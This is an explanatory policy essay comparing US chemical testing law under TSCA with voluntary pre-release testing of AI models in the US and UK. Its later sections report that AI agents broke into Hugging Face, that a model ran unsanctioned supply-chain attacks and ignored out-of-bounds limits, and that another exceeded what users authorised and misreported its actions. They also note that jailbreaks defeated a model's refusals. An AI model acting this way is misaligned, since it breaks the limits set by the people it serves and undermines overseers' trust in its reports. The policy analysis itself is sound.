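# Voluntary and mandatory safety testing before release when regulators have made no finding of risk

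## What a finding of risk is and why testing can depend on one

Pre-release safety testing means checking a product for dangers before the public can buy or use it. For new medicines, American law forbids sale until the maker has tested the product and a regulator has approved it. For many other products, a regulator can order tests only after it has formally found that the product may cause harm, and until then testing is up to the company. Neither arrangement covers advanced AI models, and no US federal law requires developers to test a model before releasing it. Developers still test their models, and some do so with government bodies that have no power to require it. People disagree about whether this voluntary testing can replace legally required tests, and much of the disagreement is about what a regulator should have to know before it can require them.

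Regulators have dealt with this problem in industrial chemicals for decades. In 1976, the U.S. Congress passed the *Toxic Substances Control Act* (TSCA), which let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require chemical companies to test their products, but only after EPA had made certain findings. Congress loosened that condition in 2016, after what the D.C. Circuit (2024) described as persistent concern about EPA's slow pace. The original version is more useful here because its finding requirement was stricter.

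### The findings in section 4

A finding of risk is a regulator's formal conclusion that a product may cause harm. The regulator publishes its reasons, a court can review them, and the finding allows the regulator to use a legal power or starts a legal duty. The trigger is the condition that starts a duty to test. It can be a finding, a size threshold (tonnes of a chemical, or the computing power used to train an AI model), or a company's intention to release a product.

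Section 4 of TSCA gave EPA two alternative grounds to require testing. The first was a finding that making, distributing, processing, using or disposing of a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". The second was a finding that companies made the chemical, or would make it, in substantial quantities, and that either substantial quantities entered the environment or could reasonably be expected to, or people had or might have significant or substantial exposure to it. Strictly speaking, only the first is a finding of risk, because the second required no view about harm. The second is closer to a size threshold, except that EPA had to prove separately for each chemical that it had crossed the threshold.

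Under either ground, EPA also had to find that existing data and experience were not enough to determine or predict the chemical's effects, and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. If EPA made all these findings, it had to require testing, because Congress wrote that the agency "shall by rule require" it. EPA also had to publish the findings with the rule.

Congress did not say how much was "substantial". Manufacturers of cumene, an industrial solvent, objected that EPA had never explained the word either, and in 1990 a federal appeals court sent the matter back to the agency (Bergeson, Campbell and Hutton, *TSCA—Chemical Testing Issues*, 2005). EPA then defined substantial production as a million pounds a year; substantial release as a million pounds or a tenth of production, whichever was lower; and substantial exposure as 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the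 general population.

### Suspicions, test results and capability measurements

A finding of risk is distinct from the steps that lead up to it, though people often confuse them. The history of one chemical, 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), shows the difference. EHA is a colourless liquid that factories use up in making metal soaps and similar products. In May 1984 the Interagency Testing Committee, a panel of federal scientists, put it on a priority list for testing, partly because its structure resembled that of chemicals known to cause cancer in animals. The listing reflected a suspicion, and although EPA had to respond to it, no company had to test anything.

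EPA also had some test results, including a laboratory study reporting that EHA increased fetal malformations in animals, though EPA described that study as unsuitable for assessing human risk. A test result shows what happened under particular conditions, and someone still has to decide what it means for people. EPA made its finding when it combined the animal studies with evidence that workers probably got EHA on their skin, and published the conclusion as the basis for a test rule. It proposed the rule in May 1985 and made it final in November 1986.

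A company can also have an alarming test result when regulators have made no finding of risk. According to EPA's *Summary of the Toxic Substances Control Act*, a company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that its chemical presents a substantial risk must tell EPA immediately. This duty does not require the company to seek such information, so a company that never tests has no results to report.

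A capability measurement, the usual product of AI testing, is further still from a finding. It records what a model did in a given test with given tools, for example how often it found and exploited a flaw in a piece of software. In the litigation over EHA, both sides accepted that the risk from a chemical depends on how toxic it is and how much of it reaches people. A capability score is roughly comparable to toxicity. Exposure would correspond to who gets access to the model, what safeguards are in place and how well defended the likely targets are. The analogy is loose, but it shows why a high score alone would not be enough for a finding of risk, even for a regulator that had a statute like TSCA to apply.

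### How much evidence the risk ground takes

A trade association and four manufacturers challenged the EHA rule in court, arguing that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more probable than not. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988). It upheld EPA's view that the agency needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that some exposure occurs and that the chemical is toxic enough, at that exposure, to present an unreasonable risk. Under this standard, EPA still could not require testing on a hunch.

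Much of the court's reasoning came from the structure of the Act. To ban or restrict a chemical under section 6, EPA had to find that it "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk. Section 4 required only a finding that a chemical "may present" such a risk, so the court reasoned that the standard for testing had to be lower. A House committee had likewise argued in 1976 that if EPA could already show that a chemical was dangerous, it should regulate the chemical rather than ask for more tests. The court held only that EPA's reading was permissible.

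The court accepted fairly modest evidence. About 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of EHA a year, at two manufacturing plants and roughly 100 processing plants. Nobody had measured how much got on their skin. The industry responded with a survey of glove use, but the surveyors visited no plants, questioned no workers, and told managers that their answers would go into comments on EPA's proposal. A quarter of the companies that replied still admitted to occasional skin contact, and the court counted the survey in EPA's favour. The animal toxicity studies used doses 10 to 30 times what a worker might receive. In one of them, 71.1 per cent of the exposed group showed fetal toxicity, against 4.4 per cent of the controls. EPA conceded that such studies are a poor guide to the effects of small doses, but replied that nobody had yet found a dose of EHA without an effect.

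Congress required that a test rule rest on substantial evidence in the record, and the courts read this as calling for closer review than most agency rules face. In *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the Third Circuit described the odd task this created for EPA, which had to produce substantial evidence of "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty".

### The circularity

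EPA wants data because it does not know whether a chemical is dangerous, but to get the data it must first show some reason to think the chemical is dangerous. Denison (2011) called this a Catch-22 in *A near-sisyphusian task*, written for the Environmental Defense Fund, which was campaigning to change the law. He wrote that EPA could rarely make the risk finding because it lacked the data that testing would supply, so it almost always relied on the quantity ground.

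EPA also needed data to require testing on the quantity ground. It often had to issue a separate rule requiring companies to report how many workers a chemical reached, and sometimes another to collect unpublished safety studies. Denison describes a rule EPA proposed in 2000 to test 37 chemicals made in high volumes. When EPA finished the rule more than five years later, it could support the findings for only 17.

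The D.C. Circuit also saw this problem. It reasoned that if the high-dose animal studies were not enough to justify requiring tests, EPA could do nothing until the government paid for better studies or a private researcher happened to publish them, and Congress had meant manufacturers to bear that cost. EPA could therefore support a finding of risk without already having the results of the tests it wanted. It could argue from chemicals of similar structure, flawed studies and ordinary facts about factory work.

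The process was slow, though. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979. EPA's survey of 2,863 high-volume chemicals, published in 1998, found a full basic set of screening data for about 7 per cent and none for 43 per cent. Stephenson (2009), a GAO director, told a House subcommittee in *Chemical Regulation* that EPA officials estimated a test rule took between 2 and 10 years to finish. For EHA, four years passed between the committee's listing and the last of the test data, even though the court refused to suspend the rule during the case.

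The count of 200 understates the power, since EPA sometimes dropped a planned rule because companies had already handed over the data. Still, EPA's difficulty seems to have come less from the strictness of the "may present" standard, which it met in both of the 1988 cases, than from the work of building a record that would survive a challenge. But EPA chose which chemicals to pursue and presumably avoided weak cases, so we can infer little from its wins in court about chemicals on which it had almost no evidence.

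### Why require findings at all

Testing costs money, and somebody has to decide who pays. In *Ausimont*, which concerned four industrial gases, EPA estimated that testing would cost between $4.8 million and $6.2 million, while the manufacturers estimated up to $9 million. EPA's figures came to about three cents a pound, and the gases had no substitutes, so the companies could pass the cost on. The maker of a small-volume chemical could not count on that. Congress had also told EPA not to "impede unduly" technological innovation, and an agency free to order any test it liked could impede it considerably.

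Requiring a finding also addresses the worry about arbitrary demands. EPA had to choose which of the thousands of substances on the market to test, and the Third Circuit would not have let it choose out of "scientific curiosity". The findings limited what EPA could ask for, because a rule could cover only effects on which data were lacking. Without some such limit, a regulator could impose excessive tests on a company it disliked, or keep asking for one more study.

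Courts can also check a finding, and scrutiny of EPA's findings did some good. EPA lowered its estimate of EHA exposure after the industry commented on it. In *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990), the cumene case, the Fifth Circuit accepted the agency's estimate of air emissions but rejected its finding that releases to water were to be expected.

These are good reasons to make a regulator justify its demands, but weaker reasons to make it show *risk*. A published production threshold would also stop EPA from unfairly singling out companies, and a court could check whether a chemical had crossed it. EPA officials told GAO that they could review far more chemicals if they could require tests once production reached a substantial volume. The drawback is that some companies would pay to test chemicals that turn out to be harmless. How much that matters depends on what the tests cost and how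 bad the harm from an untested product could be, and both may differ between AI models and solvents.

### From a company's own tests to a licence

When regulators can order tests on a product only after finding that it poses a risk, the product exists for some time before they can require testing. Several arrangements can cover that period or replace the requirement for a finding. They differ mainly in whether a company can refuse testing and what happens if it does.

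| Arrangement | Can the company decline? | What follows if it does not test |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own tests | Yes | Nothing in law |
| Public pledge to test | Yes, and it can drop the pledge later | Criticism |
| Agreement with a government tester | Yes | The tester goes without access or results |
| Enforceable consent agreement | Yes, until it signs | Legal penalties for the signatories |
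| Rule or order | No | Legal penalties for every company covered |
| Licence | Only by staying off the market | No lawful sale |

AI testing in the United States and Britain falls mostly in the upper half of the table. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models by agreement with developers.

Chemical regulators have tried more of the options between voluntary and mandatory testing. From 1979 EPA negotiated test plans with companies instead of issuing rules, and companies faced no penalty for failing to carry them out. This lasted until 1984, when a federal court held that TSCA did not allow EPA to substitute negotiated plans for rules. In 1986 EPA introduced enforceable consent agreements, which do not require it to find that a chemical may present a risk. As GAO describes the procedure, EPA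 announces the negotiation publicly, opens the meetings to anyone interested, circulates a draft for four weeks of comment and signs if there is consensus. Testing usually starts within a year. By 2005 these agreements covered about 60 chemicals. But a company has to be willing to negotiate, and an agreement generally binds only the companies that sign it, whereas a rule would cover every manufacturer and processor. EPA was also not certain that it could enforce the agreements, and conceded in one legal memorandum that the matter was "not free from doubt".

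A voluntary programme can have a mandatory backstop, a legal power that the regulator can use if companies refuse to test or test badly. Section 4 was meant to work as one, but it wasn't much of a threat because it took ten years to use.

### Where the positions part

Some people would rely on voluntary testing, some would require tests before any finding of risk, and some would keep testing voluntary but back it with enforceable duties. These groups disagree about three factual questions, and the record of chemical regulation includes reasons for concern about each position.

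Companies may not take part in voluntary testing. EPA officials told GAO that companies typically did not test new chemicals voluntarily before submitting them for review, and Stephenson reported that 85 per cent of the notices companies filed for new chemicals contained no health or safety test data. However, chemical makers had little to gain from testing, and AI developers may have more to gain.

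The quality of the tests also matters. The glove survey was a voluntary study by an independent consultant, and it could not establish what it set out to. A legal duty to test does not guarantee a well-designed study, but section 4 did at least require EPA to set standards for the data.

A testing programme could have every company signed up and every test well run, and still leave a dangerous product on sale if nobody acts on a bad result. Test data alone did not let EPA restrict a chemical, because the agency still had to show an unreasonable risk under section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act. By 2005 it had used that section against only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, most recently in 1990.

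## How AI models are tested before release without a legal duty

Developers voluntarily give government testers some of the leading AI models before release. In the United States they do so through agreements with CAISI and, since August 2026, through a framework that President Trump ordered in June. Six companies have separately promised to let outside auditors check their safety controls. Britain also relies on agreements, and its government tester is larger than CAISI.

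### CAISI's agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit that President Biden's administration created inside the Commerce Department to write standards for AI models and test them before release (Sanger, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two testing agreements in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and renegotiated the agreements to suit its own priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

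The process starts when a developer gives CAISI access to an unreleased model. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which means it has less training to refuse dangerous requests or its filters are off. Specialists from other parts of government may join the evaluation, and they regularly comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. CAISI and the developer share information about the results, and any change to the product is voluntary. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings and also cover research and tests after release.

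Removing the safeguards is part of elicitation, the effort to find the most a model can do. A model that refuses to write an attack on software may still be able to write one, so a tester who saw only refusals would underestimate it. But to learn what an ordinary user could get from the product, testers would also have to try the release version with its safeguards working. NIST did not report how often CAISI tests models both ways.

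CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on models that developers had still not released. That is roughly two a month since the first agreements, so developers and testers are clearly using the agreements. NIST gave the total just after describing work both before and after release, and did not say how many evaluations were of each kind. It also did not list the models or report how many evaluations led a developer to change something. In the announcement, NIST mentioned no minimum testing period, no fixed set of tests and no penalty for a developer that withdraws.

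One recent test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built with CAISI and released in October 2026. The questions cover dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful uses, such as a synthesis method that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models were generally about 50 per cent accurate and that the best reached about 67 per cent. Scale's researchers were more surprised that the models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dual-use.

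Scale keeps the questions private because developers can inflate a model's score by training it on a widely available test. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the results harder for outsiders to check. A score of 67 per cent also does not show how much the model would help a novice make something dangerous, which Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study.

### CAISI since October 2026

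The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official writing. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, two former government officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

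According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre had no permanent head. In April the administration had hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It had also stopped publishing reports on how particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

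CAISI still publishes some guidance. In October it worked with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to issue ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover cases in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, bypasses its operator's controls without being told to. The practices include confirming that an agent has been contained before it resumes work and notifying the government. Such guidance is useful to developers that want to test safely, but it doesn't include what CAISI found when it tested a given model.

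### The order of 2 June 2026

CAISI's agreements cover national security risks. The framework that Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 is narrower and puts different agencies in charge. It concerns cyber capabilities, above all new models' ability to find software weaknesses that people have overlooked for years. In April, Anthropic had announced that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners first, so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release. Trump's order gives the government a role in such staged releases.

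Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and decide the score or other threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. NIST, and therefore CAISI, had only a consulting role.

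A developer using the framework would go through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Protections for confidentiality and intellectual property apply.
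3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

As the order is worded, the 30 days of government access come before the partners get the model, and the public may wait longer than the partners. Press reports often describe the 30 days instead as a period before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the NSA two days with a model would comply with the order, unless the agencies set a minimum in the framework.

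The NSA director's designation somewhat resembles a finding of risk, because an official concludes that a model has crossed a threshold. Unlike EPA's findings under TSCA, though, it rests on secret criteria and triggers no legal duty. EPA made a finding to get test data, whereas the NSA decides whether to designate an unreleased model after testing it, which requires the developer's cooperation. A developer that never asks for testing will probably never have an unreleased model designated.

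The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can with a federal standard. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, adds that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, and that no public criteria exist for choosing trusted partners. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria for partners.

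Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only section 3, so Congress can still pass a licensing law and agencies keep any powers they already have under statute. The clause doesn't mention a duty to test that would leave developers free to release a model whatever the result. But the rest of the section provides no basis for such a duty, because everything in it depends on developers volunteering.

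Ropes & Gray expected that companies could come to feel obliged to join a voluntary scheme if participation was wide. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the questions still open in late July. A developer might well feel pressure to take part because it worries about how officials would treat a refusal, but refusing breaks no law.

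It is unclear whether the framework covers open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The order does not mention or exempt them, and Section 3 applies to AI developers generally. But the timetable fits these models poorly because it counts back from a release to trusted partners, a stage that developers skip if they post the parameters straight online. Users could also more easily remove any safeguard added after the government's tests. The agencies may have dealt with these problems in the framework, but they have not published it.

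### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August 2026. An official confirmed this to CBS News without giving details, and said the White House would discuss the framework with companies that Tuesday (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) found that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (*The White House says its AI framework is done*).

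Little more about the framework was public by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. CBS News got no answer to its repeated requests for comment.

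Public information about its use comes mainly from one company. In early September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". His statement is good evidence that at least one leading developer took part, but weak evidence about the quality of the review, since he has an interest in making it look good and gave no results. He did not say whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long the government had it, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

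There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret. A published cyber benchmark could show attackers what to aim for, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. Those reasons apply to the test questions, but much less to the length of a review, the number of models reviewed or the names of the companies taking part.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page document with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In this Joint Commitment, the companies undertake to check themselves and to pay others to check them. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. It has four layers:

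- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking by the model itself;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended;
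- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The Tribune says companies "must" take these steps, but the signatories used softer words. They wrote that "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and that companies *should* have robust processes and controls. In their firmest sentence, they call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They also accept that it may make sense to make the steps law over time.

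Trump called the document "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document names no supervising agency and sets no technical standard for what an auditor must test. Londono (2026) suggested in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, could pursue a company that broke its public promise. The soft wording would presumably make such a case harder, since it is easier to show that a company failed to hire an auditor than that it failed to act on a belief.

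The four layers also contain no promise to test each model before release. An auditor could find that a company's monitoring works properly without measuring what the next model can do. The companies do not promise to give a government body access, to publish the auditor's report, or to hold back a model that does badly. Sanger reported that the companies had committed to embedding outside experts in their development work, with the power to raise the alarm. The wording on external auditors is looser, and a company could satisfy it with an occasional visit from an auditor.

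The commitment became somewhat more definite on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how they would put the controls in place. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date. Outsiders can at least check these steps. The White House did not announce what would happen to a company that missed a date.

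OpenAI had already signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November, citing the Joint Commitment as one reason. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Depending on the task, OpenAI will let the evaluators see source code, training data and intermediate versions of a model.

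Much of the testing happens well before release, when models can already cause harm. During an internal evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A test in the last month before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI has said reports will follow, but it decides how much access the evaluators get and could end the arrangement.

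Companies had made voluntary pledges before the Joint Commitment. In July 2023 seven companies gave the White House commitments that included security testing before release. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that these did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2024). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries pledged to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the administration had recognised even then that pledges would not be enough, and that this was why Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump later revoked the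 order.

In November 2026, Canada, France and four other countries signed a newer pledge, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

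Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Joint Commitment. Meta and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment but were not among the five developers whose agreements CAISI had announced by May.

### UK AISI

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023 within its technology department. Sanger describes it as far larger and more powerful than CAISI. AP's comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year, which pays for staff and computing power but does not give the institute a legal right to access companies' models.

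UK AISI has published some of its results. In an early example from 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities, its ability to write software and do AI research, and the strength of its safeguards, and compared the results with those of earlier models. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Most of them got the model to give answers it should have withheld.

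The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model in October, and published them in November. They called the results preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Readers could still see what the testers had tried and where the model had failed, but the same information about the review of Astra under Trump's framework is not yet public.

### The arrangements compared

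Publication varies more than the right to refuse. A developer can decline every arrangement below without breaking a federal or British law on testing.

| Arrangement | Who tests | What they test | What they publish | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | Capabilities and risks relevant to national security, often with safeguards reduced | Some reports in the past; by August 2026 it had stopped reporting on particular systems | The developer |
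| Framework under the June 2026 order | The NSA, with other agencies | Advanced cyber capabilities | No duty to publish results or name participants | The developer |
| Joint Commitment | An internal team and an external auditor | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work | No promise to publish in the four layers | The company, even after signing |
| OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Alignment, monitoring and safeguards, including during training | Reports promised | OpenAI, which can limit access |
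| UK AISI's agreements | UK AISI, sometimes with CAISI | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Selected evaluations | The developer |

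## The case for relying on voluntary testing

Supporters of relying on voluntary testing know that a developer can refuse it, but they argue that agreements produce results sooner than rules do, cost the government less, and get more cooperation from the companies that know the product best. EPA made this argument about chemicals in 1981 and 1982. It had the legal power to require tests, so it was comparing agreements with rules it could have written.

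### EPA's argument for negotiated agreements

In March 1982 EPA told an advisory committee with members from chemical companies and from environmental and health groups that it would try to negotiate a test programme before writing a rule, though it would still write rules in some circumstances. GAO's *EPA Implementation Of Selected Aspects Of The Toxic Substances Control Act* (1982) records the reasons EPA officials gave.

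The main reason for using agreements was that they saved time. With an agreement, testing could begin within 18 months of the Interagency Testing Committee's recommendation, while a final rule took at least two and a half to three years. By late 1982 EPA was receiving data from programmes it had negotiated over the previous year or so. Officials said that rules for those chemicals would have produced no data until 1984 at the earliest. EPA's planning chart suggests that the saving came after the proposal stage, which both routes took about a year to reach. An agreement then needed only a round of public comment and EPA's acceptance, whereas EPA still had to turn a proposed rule into a final one that could withstand a court challenge.

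Agreements also used less of EPA's staff and money. In 1980, for example, Dow Chemical was planning to test whether acrylamide, an industrial chemical, causes tumours. EPA decided not to write a rule for acrylamide and to seek data on chemicals it knew less about. Officials added that negotiation led to a "cooperative and harmonious" relationship with industry. EPA could still issue a rule if talks failed or a company did not do the tests it had promised.

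Several senators asked GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, whether EPA had the authority to accept voluntary testing agreements instead of writing rules. GAO answered in December 1982 that it did "in appropriate instances". The dispute was over one of the findings in section 4, that testing "is necessary". The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that EPA would not negotiate a test plan unless testing was necessary, and that the Act then obliged it to write a rule. EPA replied that a rule is unnecessary when a company has already agreed to test. GAO found EPA's reading reasonable, partly because Congress had wanted to avoid duplicate testing and had not specifically considered voluntary agreements. A federal court rejected the policy in 1984.

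Even in 1982, GAO called the lack of enforcement a "major shortcoming" of the voluntary agreements. GAO didn't think they were contracts, because neither side meant to be bound. But a company that missed a deadline in a test rule faced a penalty of up to $25,000 a day.

The head of EPA's test rules branch expected companies to make every effort anyway, since industry supported the idea, and said that EPA could write a rule if they didn't. But a rule would have taken at least two and a half years, so a company that delayed risked fairly little. GAO (1984) later reported that EPA had still not finished the rules for 22 chemicals it had already decided needed testing, which supports EPA's complaint that rules were slow.

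EPA's agreements were fairly open. The agency intended to publish the schedule and the results, and the public could comment at four points. The advisory committee supported the policy but warned that outsiders would find it very difficult to contribute during the negotiations. The White House's framework for AI models is unpublished and not comparably open, so EPA's experience is a poor precedent for it in that respect.

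### The same argument for AI

The argument from speed is stronger for AI than it was for chemicals, because both the models and the tests change within months. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target, and had results by September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An agency that started writing a rule in July and took as long as EPA did would have finished in 2029.

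The direct reply is that Congress could require testing by law and let a technical body update the methods, so nobody would have to amend a rule each time a better test came along.

A new test can also give false comfort. UK AISI ran different tests on GPT-6 Astra before its release, in simulated settings with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs Astra carried on after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. UK AISI's figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, and Astra may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation. Still, OpenAI's result alone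 would have suggested that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its limits, while UK AISI's suggests the opposite. This is an argument for more than one tester, which a voluntary system allows but can't guarantee.

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Londono also begins his defence of the Joint Commitment with flexibility. He says rules imposed before any harm has occurred tend to be too prescriptive and to hold back innovation. Under the Joint Commitment, by contrast, a company must show an outside auditor that its process for reducing risk is sound, and the auditor may find a flaw before anyone gets hurt. The company chooses its own auditor, who needs no government licence. An obvious objection is that the company could choose a lenient one.

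Another argument is that developers will share more if they aren't helping the government build a case against them. This is plausible, since developers already give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and a company that feared a penalty might hand over only what the law required. But the best evidence for the general claim is what EPA officials told GAO about harmonious relations, and GAO did not compare companies' disclosures under agreements and under rules. A law could also require access and forbid the government to use the results to punish the company.

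The White House's case against burdensome rules is largely about competition with China. It argues that if American developers had to wait for permission while Chinese developers did not, the United States could lose its lead, and its rivals would then have the most capable models. In line with this, the June order says that its testing section does not authorise a licensing requirement. The concern is strongest for licensing, because a slow regulator could delay a release indefinitely. It is much weaker for a testing requirement with a fixed time limit, because a 30-day test takes 30 days whether or not the law requires it, and Congress could apply the same requirement to Chinese models offered in the United States.

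### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Voluntary testing would matter little if companies ignored their own bad results. The best recent evidence that they don't comes from OpenAI, which said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had done badly in internal tests. No federal law required OpenAI to run those tests or act on them.

GPT-6.1 Astra did more than its users had authorised without checking with them, and it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it would also use external tools when doing so was unsafe. However,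 it had become less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence and obedience seem to conflict here, and OpenAI had to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep working on the underlying model.

OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch while competing closely with Anthropic supports the case for voluntary testing. The company didn't have to build a record for a court before acting. The government might well have missed the problem, since the June framework is about cyber capabilities and a model can misreport its work without having strong ones.

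However, OpenAI's customers would have noticed these faults. A business does not want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to fix the problem. A harder case would be a model that customers like but that puts other people at risk, for example by being very good at breaking into those people's computers. OpenAI has released several models that meet the "Critical" cyber threshold in its own safety rules. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. OpenAI says that its safeguards are adequate for this level of risk. It may be right, but it also wrote the threshold and decided that the safeguards were good enough.

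The delay was also short. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new Astra model than OpenAI had planned. We can't tell from this whether OpenAI would hold back a model for a year, or when a rival had just overtaken it.

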